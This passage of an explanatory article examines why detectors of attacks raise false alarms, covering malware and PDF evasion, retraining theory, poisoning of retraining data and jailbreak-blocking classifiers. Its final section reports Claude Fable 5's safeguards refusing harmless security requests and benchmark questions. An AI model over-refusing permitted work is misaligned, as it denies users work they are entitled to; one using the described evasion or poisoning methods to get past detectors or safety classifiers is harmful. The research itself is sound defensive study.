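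Tests on batches of images have the same weakness. Kaya applied a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy to photographs with simulated snow, and it raised an alarm for every batch of 100. These alarms were correct because the aim was to detect bad weather, but an operator using the same kind of test to find attackers would have counted them all as false. Kaya then deliberately altered the snowy images to make them statistically similar to ordinary ones, and the test raised no alarms, even for batches of 300.

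### From test machines to users' computers

In malware detection, harmless and malicious programs often change together. Many detectors watch what a program does as it runs. Their developers usually collect training data in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, but the detectors are then used on customers' computers. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, measured the difference between the two settings using about a million recordings that an antivirus company made on its customers' computers in 2018.

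Detectors trained and tested in a sandbox caught about 95% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On users' computers, the best sandbox-trained detectors caught about 17%. Kaya and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test to keep the false-alarm rate at exactly 1%, so the deterioration could appear only as missed malware, not as more false alarms.

The AUROC gives a rough idea of the false-alarm rate an operator would have had to accept to catch 95% of malware. For one kind of detector, the AUROC fell from 0.990 in the sandbox to 0.784 on users' computers. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.784 would need a false-alarm rate of about 70% to catch 95% of malware. The real scores don't follow this model closely, since it predicts a detection rate of 11% at 1% false alarms and Kaya and colleagues measured 17%. Still, restoring the original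 detection rate would have meant accepting a very large number of false alarms.

Some of the trouble came from quirks of the sandboxes. In one sandbox, a file name associated with the music service Spotify appeared in the recordings of 3% of programs, all of them malware. It probably came from software already installed on the test machine. On users' computers, the same name appeared only in recordings of harmless programs. A detector trained on recordings from that sandbox could therefore learn to treat the name as a sign of malware.

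The harmless programs also differed from those in the sandbox test data. Antivirus products run quicker checks first and leave only the undecided cases for a detector that watches programs run. Nearly 8% of the harmless programs among these cases were from Microsoft, and almost all of those were updates to its antivirus product, Windows Defender. These updates make sensitive changes to a computer, as malware does. Even a detector trained on recordings from users' computers gave them about two and a half times the average score of harmless programs. The sandbox test data included only two such updates.

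Kaya and colleagues measured how often a detector of unusual inputs rejected recordings of harmless programs. They set it to reject 10% of recordings from one sandbox. On users' computers, it rejected 53% of the malicious recordings and 39% of the harmless ones. Even in a second sandbox, run by another company, it rejected 37% of the harmless recordings. If an operator had treated each rejection as an alarm, the move to users' computers would have roughly quadrupled the false-alarm rate.

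### Malware detectors over time

Time affects the two classes less evenly. Kaya and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work on malware evolution, in which drift detectors rejected malware at much higher rates than harmless programs. In terms of the formula for *F*, that kind of drift leads mainly to missed attacks.

Figures for performance over time often hide the difference. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, tested three detectors of Android malware on 129,000 apps spanning about three years. They argued that published scores as high as 0.99 were inflated, because researchers had split their data in ways that ignored the order of events, or had used unrealistic proportions of malware. The scores in question are F₁ scores, which combine both kinds of error:

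$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

An F₁ score can fall because the detector misses more malware, because it flags more harmless apps, or because malware makes up a smaller share of its inputs. For example, a detector with a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has an F₁ score of 0.85 when half of its inputs are malicious and 0.13 when one in a thousand is. A decline in the score over several years therefore does not show that the false-alarm rate has risen.

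*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the work, found that performance could remain uneven over time even when developers kept retraining their detectors. To separate the causes of this unevenness, researchers would need to report each period's false-alarm and detection rates at a threshold chosen in advance.

### Isolating the attackers' part

The detector and threshold were fixed in these experiments, so the large rises in the false-alarm rate could only have come from changes in harmless inputs. Ordinary changes in traffic are therefore enough to multiply false alarms several times over. The experiments don't show that such changes cause most false alarms in live use, where operators also respond to attackers.

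Of these studies, the one using malware recordings comes closest to showing the attackers' contribution. Much malware checks whether it is running in a sandbox and, if so, stops before doing anything incriminating. Kaya and colleagues cite estimates that between 40% and 80% of malware does this. Such malware leaves a very short recording, so detectors trained in a sandbox learn to give short recordings high scores. On users' computers, short recordings are no more likely than others to come from malware, and harmless programs that do very little can also produce them. The attackers' evasion had thus led the detectors to rely on a misleading sign of malware. But the researchers reset the threshold for each test, so they did not measure how many false alarms resulted.

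Field evidence is stronger for planted files than for evasion. Microsoft traced its false alarms of March 2013 to planted files but did not publish a false-alarm rate to compare with the laboratory figures. Users have also complained about Claude Fable 5's filters in live use, but complaints alone are not enough to tell whether the filters changed or people's requests did.

To measure how much of a change in false alarms attackers caused, a company could run its old and new detectors on harmless inputs from before and after a wave of attacks. It would also need a record of why it made each update, because developers change detectors for many reasons besides attacks. Even then, attackers could have indirectly changed the harmless inputs, for example if honest software companies had started to pack their programs to protect them from tampering.

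## Why retraining on shifted data should help, and how it is done

When inputs change, developers usually retrain the detector on data that include the shifted inputs. This should help in principle, but it also changes the scores of harmless inputs, so it can cause false alarms, as it did when researchers added packed malware to the training data.

### The argument for retraining

A training procedure looks for the detector that makes the fewest mistakes on the data it has. How well that detector does on other data depends on how similar the two sets of data are. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that holds for every detector *g* the procedure could have chosen. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it is

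$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}(g) \;\le\; \text{error}_{\text{old}}(g) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda$$

Each error is the fraction of all inputs that *g* labels wrongly. The distance *d* measures how much the old and new inputs differ. Any two detectors of the same kind disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones, and *d* is twice the largest difference between those fractions for any such pair. Developers can roughly estimate *d* without labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better the classifier does, the further apart the two sets are. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors on the old and new inputs that any single detector of this kind can achieve. If λ is large, no detector of this kind does well on both.

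Evasion can increase both terms. Attackers' new inputs differ from their old ones, which raises *d*, and some have features that used to indicate harmless inputs, which raises λ. A low error on old data then no longer guarantees a low error on new data. The error on new data may still be low if the shift doesn't affect the detector's decisions, but attackers choose changes that do. If the developer trains on data from the new distribution, *d* is zero, and the remaining error depends on how well the features separate the classes.

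However, the bound applies to the average error over all inputs, which is the wrong measure for a detector of rare attacks. If one input in a thousand is malicious, attackers can change everything they send and raise the overall error by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if every attack gets through. Developers therefore need to consider each class separately. The argument still works for malicious inputs, but pure evasion doesn't change the harmless ones, so there is nothing to repair there. Retraining lets the operator recover detections without lowering the threshold as far, and so with fewer extra false alarms.

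The argument also holds only if the developer has correctly labelled examples of the new attacks and attackers still use those attacks after the update.

### A detector with two features

The threshold example used a single score, so retraining had nothing to adjust. With two features, it can change how much each one counts. Suppose that the features are independent and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless inputs have means of (0, 0) and malicious inputs have means of (3, 2.5). The best score weights each feature by the difference between its two means:

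$$s = 3x_1 + 2.5x_2$$

Attackers then lower the mean of the first feature to 0, the same as for harmless inputs, but they cannot change the second feature without breaking the attack. A detector retrained on enough of the new attacks uses only the second feature, $x_2$.

To compare the detectors, let δ be the distance between the average scores of the two classes, measured in standard deviations of the score. It is $\sqrt{3^2 + 2.5^2} = 3.91$ before the attack. With the old weights, the attack reduces it to $2.5^2/3.91 = 1.60$, and retraining brings it back up to 2.5. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate is

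$$D = \Phi(\delta - 2.326)$$

where Φ is again the fraction of a standard bell curve below a given value.

| Situation | δ | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | False-alarm rate needed to catch 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3.91 | 94% | 1% |
| Under attack, old detector | 1.60 | 23% | 49% |
| Under attack, retrained detector | 2.50 | 57% | 18% |

If 1,000 of a million inputs are malicious, an operator who requires the classifier to catch 94% of them would get about 491,000 false alarms without retraining and 178,000 with it. Retraining avoids about two thirds of the false alarms the attack adds, but the operator still gets nearly 18 times as many as before the attack.

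Retraining helps here because the old detector still gives most of its weight to the first feature, which no longer helps distinguish malicious inputs from harmless ones. Harmless inputs with a high value for that feature get high scores, so the threshold has to stay high to avoid flagging them. The retrained detector ignores the feature but can't replace the information it used to provide, so the detection rate doesn't get back to 94% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

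### Conserved features

The second feature in the example is what Tong and colleagues call a conserved feature. If attackers make every other feature look exactly as it does in harmless inputs, the conserved features alone determine how much retraining can achieve. With independent bell curves of standard deviation 1, and $\Delta_j$ for the difference between the class means of feature *j*, the best possible separation is

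$$\delta = \sqrt{\sum_{j\ \text{conserved}} \Delta_j^2}$$

Suppose the second feature is not conserved either, and attackers bring its mean down to 0 as well. Malicious inputs then have the same distribution as harmless ones, so δ and the upper bound on *D* − *F* are both 0, and every detector flags the same fraction of malicious and harmless inputs. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% catches 1% of attacks, and to catch 94% it would have to flag 94% of harmless inputs. Retraining doesn't help, however many new attacks the developer collects. In the original example, where the second feature is conserved, restoring full performance would take a new conserved feature with a difference of 3, as informative as the one the attackers neutralised.

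It can be hard to tell which features are conserved. EvadeML lowered PDFrate's count of the JavaScript in malicious PDFs, a feature that might seem sure to be conserved. Tong and colleagues developed a way to identify conserved features automatically for a particular detector, using an automated attack. A feature that survives one attack method might not survive another, so the reliability of the resulting list depends on the attack used.

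If a developer wrongly treats a feature as conserved, attackers can change it and evade the detector. Training against simulated attacks that change a useful feature, when real attackers can't, makes the detector rely less on that feature. In the example, simulated attacks with both means at 0 would look just like harmless inputs, and training on them would make the detector ignore the second feature too.

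### Reusing old examples

A developer may have only a few examples of a new attack but many of older ones. Ben-David and colleagues analysed how to combine the two, by choosing the detector that minimises

$$\alpha\,\text{error}_{\text{new}}(g) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{error}_{\text{old}}(g)$$

on the training data, with α between 0 and 1. Old examples make the estimate less noisy but pull the detector towards the old distribution. According to their bound, once there are enough new examples, the developer should ignore the old ones completely, no matter how many there are. The number needed is roughly $C/A^2$, where *C* measures the detector's complexity and *A* is the gap between the distributions, ½*d* + λ. For a score with about 1,600 weights and a gap of 0.715, this comes to about 3,130 examples. The figure comes from an upper bound, so it indicates the pattern better than the exact number.

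After pure evasion, only the malicious examples are out of date. The old harmless examples still represent harmless traffic, and discarding them would leave the developer with less data for keeping false alarms down.

Another approach is to reweight the old examples so that they resemble the new data. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied models that are too simple to capture the true relationship between inputs and outcomes. With enough data, the best weight for each old example is then the ratio of the new probability to the old:

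$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Averaging the weighted loss over the old data gives the same result, in expectation, as averaging the ordinary loss over the new data. For example, if order confirmations made up 1% of an office's old mail and make up 10% of its new mail, each old confirmation gets a weight of 10 and every other message a weight of 0.91. The developer needs to know what the new mail looks like but doesn't need labels for it. A filter retrained this way should raise fewer false alarms on order confirmations, because mistakes on them now count ten times as much in the loss.

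Reweighting works for covariate shift, where the correct label for each input stays the same. It can fail when attackers disguise their files and the detector examines only part of each file. Among the office's 1,000 PDF files, 0.6% of those with fonts were malicious before attackers started adding fonts, and 10% were afterwards. Reweighting increases the influence of the old files with fonts by about a tenth, but still only 0.6% of them are malicious, so the detector continues to treat fonts as a sign that a file is safe.

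The weights can instead depend on both the input and its label, but the developer then needs labelled examples of the new attacks to estimate them. Even with those labels, the old data may contain no examples like the new attacks to reweight. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proved that reweighting gives the correct expected loss if the old data cover every kind of input that occurs in the new data. If they don't, reweighting understates the loss of every classifier because the estimate leaves out inputs with no old counterpart, so a detector that misses every attack of a new kind can look as good as one that catches them all.

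Fang and colleagues illustrated this with points in a grid of four squares. The old data came only from the two squares on the left, while the new data came from all four. Reweighting worked for one arrangement of the labels because the pattern on the left happened to continue on the right, but it failed completely for another. To solve this, they split the labelled new examples into those that resemble old data and those that don't. They use the similar ones to calculate weights and add the others directly to the training set.

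Reweighting can also fail in practice even when the old data technically cover the new. According to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017), a few examples, or even one, can receive such large weights that they dominate training. The usual guarantees require the average squared weight to be finite, but a finite average can still be too large for reweighting to work well. In the two-feature example, old attacks very occasionally have a first feature near 0, so a developer could in principle reweight old attacks to stand in for new ones. The average squared weight would be $e^9$, or about 8,100. By a common rule of thumb, dividing the number of weighted examples by this average gives the equivalent number of unweighted examples, so 10,000 old attacks would be worth little more than a single new attack.

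### Training against simulated attacks

Instead of waiting for new attacks, a developer can generate them. The retraining procedure of Li and colleagues uses a simulated attacker and works with any kind of detector:

1. Train the detector on the original data.
2. For each malicious example in the original data, let the simulated attacker find its best disguise against the current detector.
3. Add every disguise that is not already in the training data, with the label "malicious", and keep everything added earlier.
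4. Train the detector again on the enlarged data.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the attacker produces nothing new.

The simulated attacker looks for an input with a low score that doesn't differ too much from the original. With $f(x)$ for the detector's score and $c(x, x_i)$ for the cost of changing $x_i$ into *x*, it minimises

$$f(x) + c(x, x_i)$$

The procedure picks a feature at random, improves it as much as possible, and moves on to another. If the best result still sets off an alarm, the attacker sends the original input, since a disguise that doesn't work has no value. The procedure is certain to stop if the number of possible disguises is finite.

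Li and colleagues proved that the training loss at the end is an upper bound on the lowest loss that any detector of this kind could achieve against the simulated attacker. When the procedure stops, every disguise that the attacker would use against the final detector is already in the training data. The final training loss therefore includes the loss on all of those disguises and on all the harmless examples, plus a nonnegative loss on original attacks and earlier disguises. So the final detector's loss under attack is no higher than its training loss. A low final training loss means that the detector will withstand this attacker, at least on the training examples. A high one is less informative, because it may come from the original attacks and earlier disguises.

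The guarantee requires that the developer never remove an attack or reduce its weight, even, as Li and colleagues point out, to restore the original balance between malicious and harmless examples. But without that balance, the detector may overestimate how common attacks are. Suppose that the retrained detector in the two-feature example raises an alarm when its estimated odds of malice exceed a fixed level, and that its false-alarm rate is 1%. If the developer adds nine similar attacks for each one already in the training data, the estimated odds rise tenfold and the false-alarm rate rises to 8%, even though the harmless inputs haven't changed. The operator can undo this increase by choosing a new threshold on harmless data, without changing the scores.

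The simulated attacker also has to be at least as good as the real one. For many models of evasion, finding the best disguise is computationally intractable, so the developer must use an approximate search, and a real attacker may find something better. Li and colleagues addressed part of this problem by restarting their search from many random points. They proved a weaker bound with an extra term that depends on how often the search falls short of the best disguise. Their approach covers attackers who search harder, but not those who make kinds of changes the simulation doesn't allow.

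### Whether repeated retraining settles

Against real attackers, each update changes the data the detector will face next. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for any model whose use affects the data, and one of its examples is fraud detection. In the paper's notation, using a model with parameters θ results in data with distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. Retraining the current model, with parameters $\theta_t$, on the latest data means choosing new parameters $\theta_{t+1}$ that minimize the average loss on data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$.

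A model is *performatively stable* if it is already the best model for the data that results from deploying it, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

Retraining is certain to converge to such a model if the data respond weakly enough. Let ε be the most that the distribution can move for each unit of change in θ. The distance between distributions here is the average distance by which one would have to move inputs to turn one distribution into the other. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss around its lowest point, and let β limit how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the parameters and the data. The condition is

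$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of about a thousand. If any of the assumptions fails, convergence is no longer guaranteed, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also stresses. In one counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues, the model predicts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

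They also simulated loan applicants who change their features to get a better credit score. Each applicant shifts a feature in proportion to its weight in the model, so a slightly different model leads to slightly different applications. With repeated retraining, the model stopped changing within a few rounds when applicants could change their features only a little, but it kept changing when they could change them a lot.

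Attackers are unlikely to meet the condition on ε. An attacker only has to get below a threshold, and if two disguises work about equally well, a tiny update to the model can make all the attackers switch from one to the other. The distribution then jumps, and no finite ε can describe the response. The theory of Perdomo and colleagues also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whereas attackers learn new methods and share them. In addition, the loss of a neural network generally doesn't have the shape the theory requires.

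Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, showed that retraining can cycle even when the detector is a simple weighted sum of features. In their model, the adversary can shift every feature by a limited amount, and the developer retrains only on the latest attacks. If the adversary can push a feature's average past the midpoint between the classes, retraining either reverses the sign of that feature's weight or sets it to zero. If enough features can be pushed this far, the detector never settles.

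The two-feature example can behave the same way. Suppose attackers lower the first feature's mean to −1 rather than 0. A detector retrained on only these attacks treats low values as malicious and catches 64% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But if the attackers then return to their original, undisguised files, it catches only 13%. A detector that used only the conserved feature would catch 57% in either case. Balcan and colleagues found this kind of detector at the equilibrium of their game, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Their detector gives no weight to features that the adversary can push past the midpoint.

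Keeping old attacks in the training data makes such cycles less likely. The advice to drop old data once there are enough new examples assumes that the new distribution will last, which may not hold when attackers can return to an old method.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved a much more general result in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. A developer retrains on the whole history of data, and at the end chooses at random among all the successive models instead of using only the last one. If the loss is strongly convex, this mixture becomes stable however the data respond, even if a small change in the model makes them jump. In the example that alternated between 0 and 1, training on the whole history brings the predictions close to ½. The result also covers data that depend on all the earlier models, as attacks do when attackers remember what worked. A follow-up,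 *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), shows how to find stable mixtures with exponentially fewer deployments. That could matter for a detector, since each flawed version may cause missed attacks or false alarms.

The guarantee assumes that the data respond to whichever model is in use, but an attacker might prepare an input that gets past most of the models in the mixture. Stability also means only that no single model would have had a lower average loss on the same data. A stable detector may still miss most attacks if attacks are rare or the features no longer separate the classes.

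## What retraining has done to false alarms in practice

EvadeML, the program that disguises malicious PDFs, gave researchers a ready supply of attacks for retraining detectors. Two groups used it to retrain the 2016 version of Hidost, a redesign of the detector that EvadeML first defeated, and their results seem to contradict each other.

Evans presented his group's figures in the 2016 talk that also covered Gmail:

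| Version of Hidost | False-alarm rate | Malicious files that EvadeML got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 100% |
| Retrained on evasive files | 77% | 49% |
| Retrained on evasive files and new harmless files | 0% | 100% |

Retraining either made the detector useless for ordinary files or did not help against EvadeML. Evans titled the slide "(Probably) Doesn't Work" and noted that more experiments were in progress.

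A year later, Tong and colleagues reported a much better result. Before retraining, their detector caught only 2% of malicious test files after EvadeML tried to disguise them. After retraining, it caught 99%, and it still separated ordinary malicious and harmless files about as well as before, with an AUROC above 0.999.

### Why the two Hidost results differ

The experiments differed in several ways:

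| | Evans | Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of detector | Random forest, in which many decision trees vote | Support vector machine, which fits a boundary between the classes |
| Retraining | One set of results with new harmless files and one without | Up to ten rounds, each adding new disguises of 40 malicious files |
| Harmless training files | Original files, with or without new ones | The same 4,476 files throughout |
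| Test on harmless files | False-alarm rate | ROC curve, using 4,459 files from the same archive as the training files |

Tong and colleagues added no harmless files, so their experiment is closest to the one where Evans got 77% false alarms. The choice of harmless test files may explain much of the gap. Evans's slide lists an accuracy of 99.83% on the test set for all three versions of Hidost. At that accuracy, the second version could have flagged 77% of the harmless files in the set only if they made up no more than about 0.2% of it. Unless the slide contains a mistake, the 77% probably comes from other harmless files, perhaps ones unlike those in the original training data. Tong and colleagues tested on harmless files from a familiar source, which might not reveal such a problem.

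The number of retraining rounds may also matter. Retraining a detector once exposes it only to evasions that worked against the original version, and EvadeML can search for new ones. Tong and colleagues retrained repeatedly, using a version of Li and colleagues' procedure, and then tested the detector on 100 other malicious files.

The two groups also measured false alarms differently. Tong and colleagues tested resistance to EvadeML at a fixed threshold of zero, but judged performance on ordinary files by the ROC curve, which covers all thresholds. If retraining had raised every file's score by the same amount, the curve would not have changed, but false alarms at the fixed threshold would have increased. Their result shows that the retrained detector still ranked files well, but not how many harmless files it flagged at the threshold where it resisted 99% of attacks.

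All three explanations are inferences from the set-ups. Choosing between them would take an experiment that varied one difference at a time.

### Real disguises and simulated ones

Tong and colleagues also retrained detectors on simulated changes to feature vectors. They then tested every detector against EvadeML. The percentages are the shares of malicious test files that EvadeML failed to disguise:

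| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained on EvadeML's files | Retrained on simulated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, 2013 version | 16% | 96% | 60% |
| Hidost, 2016 version | 2% | 99% | 70% |
| PDFrate, numerical features | 2% | 96% | 100% |
| PDFrate, yes-or-no features | 100% | Not needed | 100% |

The first figure is a correction to the original EvadeML experiment, in which every malicious file got past the 2013 version. Tong and colleagues found a small error in the program's code, and about 84% of files got past in their own test.

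Retraining on simulated changes made the numerical version of PDFrate completely resistant, but much worse on ordinary files. Its AUROC fell to slightly below 0.99, and it lost the most detections at false-alarm rates below 15%, a range that includes every rate an operator would accept. The 2016 version of Hidost kept an AUROC above 0.999 after the same retraining, but it caught noticeably fewer attacks at false-alarm rates below 1%. To keep the old detection rate, an operator would have had to accept more false alarms.

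A likely reason is that the simulated attacker could change features that real attackers must leave unchanged, so the detectors learned to rely less on those features. EvadeML avoided this problem by checking that each file it produced still did harm.

PDFrate's last row shows that retraining was not always the best remedy. Tong and colleagues replaced PDFrate's counts and sizes with yes-or-no features, and EvadeML then failed every time, even though the detector had not been trained on the files it produced. The change may have helped because an attacker can adjust a count gradually and see how the score changes, whereas a small edit often leaves a yes-or-no feature unchanged.

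### When the features no longer differ

Maiorca and colleagues (2017) examined a limit of retraining in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*. Flash was Adobe's format for animations and games on web pages, and attackers used it to exploit bugs in the Flash player. The researchers built a detector that combined features of a file's structure with features of its code. Malicious files could evade it after small changes, and retraining on the changed files did not always restore protection. The researchers argued that retraining fails when the features of disguised files can't be told apart from those of harmless ones.

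Evans's third version of Hidost cleared the harmless files but also let every disguised one through. Hidost's features probably still distinguished EvadeML's files from harmless ones, because Tong and colleagues got good results with the same general kind of feature, the structural elements of a PDF. Evans's retraining had probably just not produced a classifier that used the difference.

### Harmless files that an update newly flags

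An update can leave the false-alarm rate unchanged and still cause trouble, because the new detector may flag harmless files that the old one did not. Kozak, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) counted these files individually in *Updating Windows Malware Detectors*, along with malicious programs that the old detector caught and the new one missed.

Their original detector was a set of decision trees trained on Windows programs from 2018 and earlier. The new training data contained 100,000 harmless programs and 119,411 malicious ones that seven attack tools had disguised. The researchers fine-tuned the original detector, meaning they continued to train it on the new data, and also trained a replacement from scratch on the old and new data together. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 24,202 harmless test programs from before 2022, then kept those thresholds when they tested the detectors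 on programs from 2022 to 2024.

| | Original | Fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Programs from before 2022** | | | |
| False-alarm rate (set in advance) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Detection rate | 91.1% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| Harmless programs newly flagged | – | 56 | 154 |
| Malicious programs newly missed | – | 31 | 169 |
| **Programs from 2022 to 2024** | | | |
| False-alarm rate | 3.51% | 3.61% | 3.69% |
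| Detection rate | 70.8% | 78.6% | 53.9% |
| Harmless programs newly flagged | – | 113 | 265 |
| Malicious programs newly missed | – | 45 | 1,640 |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector wrongly flags about 242 of the older programs. The detector trained from scratch flagged 154 that the original had passed, nearly two thirds of its false alarms. It must have cleared about as many that the original had flagged, since the total stayed the same. People who use the newly flagged programs would suddenly find them blocked. Kozak and colleagues warn that an update could even stop parts of Windows from running.

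Kozak and colleagues suggest that the disguises themselves may have caused the new false alarms. Some attack tools alter only a few bytes, and others insert material from harmless software, so the training data contained programs labelled malicious that closely resembled harmless ones. They also trained a separate classifier only on disguised malware and harmless programs. It learned to recognise one tool's output partly by its size, because the tool added an average of roughly one to three million bytes. They point out that such a classifier can easily flag a harmless program just for being large.

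On the later programs, the original detector's false alarm rate rose from 1% to 3.51% without an update, so newer harmless software accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the increase. Fine-tuning added 0.10 points, and training from scratch added 0.18. In this experiment, ordinary change in harmless programs raised false alarms far more than training on attacks did. However, the update also included 100,000 harmless programs, which may have limited the increase from training on attacks.

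At stricter thresholds, training from scratch did much worse than keeping the original detector. With thresholds that had given 0.1% false alarms on the older programs, the original detector flagged 0.03% of the later harmless programs and caught 51% of the malware, while the detector trained from scratch flagged 0.10% and caught less than 8%. On programs from the same period as the training data, the update had raised the detection rate from 52% to 86%, so an operator who judged it on those programs would have expected it to do better.

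Kozak and colleagues' own solution, EXE-scanner, leaves the original detector in place and uses the separate classifier to check only the files that the detector passes, so it cannot lose any earlier detections. It flagged no additional harmless files among either the older or the later programs. It raised the detection rate to 96.7% on the older programs, but only from 70.75% to 70.87% on the later ones.

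### New attacks on retrained detectors

A detector that withstands one attack tool may fail against another. Tong and colleagues tested their retrained PDF detectors with MalGAN, which trains one neural network to disguise malware and another to imitate the detector. Those retrained on EvadeML's files, including the 2016 version of Hidost with its 99% resistance, were vulnerable. Detectors retrained on simulated changes held up, provided that the simulated attacker could not alter conserved features. Apparently the detectors retrained on EvadeML's files had learned patterns specific to EvadeML, while those that held up had used the conserved features to learn something about malicious PDFs in general. An older attack, which copies the features of a chosen harmless PDF, failed against all the retrained detectors.

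Attackers can also rerun a known tool against the improved detector. Kozak and colleagues first tested EXE-scanner on files disguised to fool the detectors it was protecting. With its help, those detectors caught 90% and 76% of the files from two versions of a tool called MAB-Malware. When the tool was given the combined system's decisions as it ran, the detection rates fell to 18% and 39%. The system still caught at least 87% of files from each of the other five attacks in this test. A high detection rate on the attacks used for training is therefore weak evidence of how well the updated system will detect files from attackers who can test them against it.

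Each new attack can prompt another update, which may cause new false alarms, and attackers often work faster than developers. Retraining the 2013 version of Hidost took about six days on two servers, whereas EvadeML took an average of five minutes to disguise a file so that Hidost would miss it. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) reports that attackers often had this kind of computational advantage in large-scale experiments.

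### Late and missing labels

In these experiments, the researchers knew which files were malicious because they had disguised them themselves. A company has to find the attacks among all the files its detector passed, and by the time it has labelled them and updated the detector, the attackers may have changed their method. Suppose that attackers change their method every 60 days and that an update takes 30. The detector is then trained on the current attack only half the time, but any false alarms the update causes continue until someone corrects the detector.

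Companies also can't label everything. Yang, Lie and Papernot, in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a common way to choose what to label. A separate *drift detector* picks out the programs that differ most from the training data, and analysts examine those and add them to the next training set. In one of their experiments, analysts could check 500 of 6,212 programs, or 8%. Malware that fools the classifier and also looks ordinary to the drift detector gets through and never becomes a training example, even though it is the malware that most needs a label.

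Yang and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could fool a malware classifier and its drift detector at once. The simulated attacker knew a tenth of the victim's training data and looked for a single change that would disguise any malicious program. Larger changes usually help an attacker get past a malware classifier, but they eventually backfired against the drift detector CADE, because the altered programs became so unlike normal software that CADE sent them to the analysts. Another drift detector, Transcendent, measured distance from the boundary between the classes, so it could treat a program far over on the harmless side as typical, however odd the program was.

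The attacker could also tamper with the retraining data by adding the same change to harmless programs. Analysts would correctly label these as harmless, and the retrained classifier would learn to classify anything with the change as harmless, including malware. Here too, adding more altered programs could backfire. CADE compresses each program into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the program from them. When it had many altered programs to reconstruct, it spread them out, and some ended up far enough from ordinary harmless software to look suspicious. These experiments measured missed attacks rather than false alarms, but they show that an attacker can influence which examples a developer learns from without falsifying any labels.

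Wrong labels in the retraining data can do more damage. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) simulated a company that uses another detector to label its new training examples. Disguised malware that fools the labelling detector enters the training data labelled as harmless. The share of disguised test files that evaded the company's detector rose from 26.1% before the update to 92.8% after an update in which mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data.

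The usual test did not reveal the problem. The detector's F₁ score on ordinary files was 0.996 before and after retraining, because the test set contained none of the disguised files. To notice the problem, a developer would have had to test on disguised malware with reliable labels.

When all the labels were correct, adding the same kind of file made the detector better at catching disguised malware. It generally still improved when a tenth of the added files were mislabelled, but it got worse when a fifth or more were. On a second, more varied dataset, the detector could tolerate a fifth being mislabelled. The jump to 92.8% may not carry over to other detectors, because it comes from a dataset with only 17 malware families and many similar files. The detector trained on that dataset caught only 28% of the malware in the second.

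This kind of poisoning causes missed attacks. False alarms come from mislabelling harmless samples as malicious, such as packed programs labelled as malware in the training data, or from correctly labelled attacks like the one on SpamBayes.

### Quick updates for language models

Developers of language models face the same problem with jailbreaks. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed that developers concentrate on blocking new jailbreaks soon after they appear, instead of trying to build an unbreakable defence. In their method, a language model writes many variations on one or a few examples of a jailbreak, and the developer trains a classifier on them. Given one example of each type of jailbreak, their best version cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and of less familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15.

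Those factors measure only attacks. A classifier that refused every request would score even better on them, so a developer also needs to know how many more harmless requests the updated classifier refuses. Results can also differ between models. When Tehabsim and colleagues later gave a jailbreak detector examples of one attack, it learned to catch that attack on three models but got worse at catching every kind of attack on the fourth.

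Companies now make such updates to products with many users. Anthropic's response to a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 is unusually well documented, because the company acknowledged that the update led to more false alarms.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. When its safety classifiers fired on a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

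This is not a false-alarm rate, because it includes alarms on real misuse, but it does set a limit on one. If *b* is the fraction of sessions that are malicious, the fraction of harmless sessions with an alarm is at most

$$\frac{0.05}{1-b}$$

which is barely more than 5% if nearly all sessions are harmless. The limit applies to the average user, and some users can have a much higher rate.

Security researchers were among the first to complain. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, reported that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations that test AI models could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their questions or passed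 them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, it did this every time.

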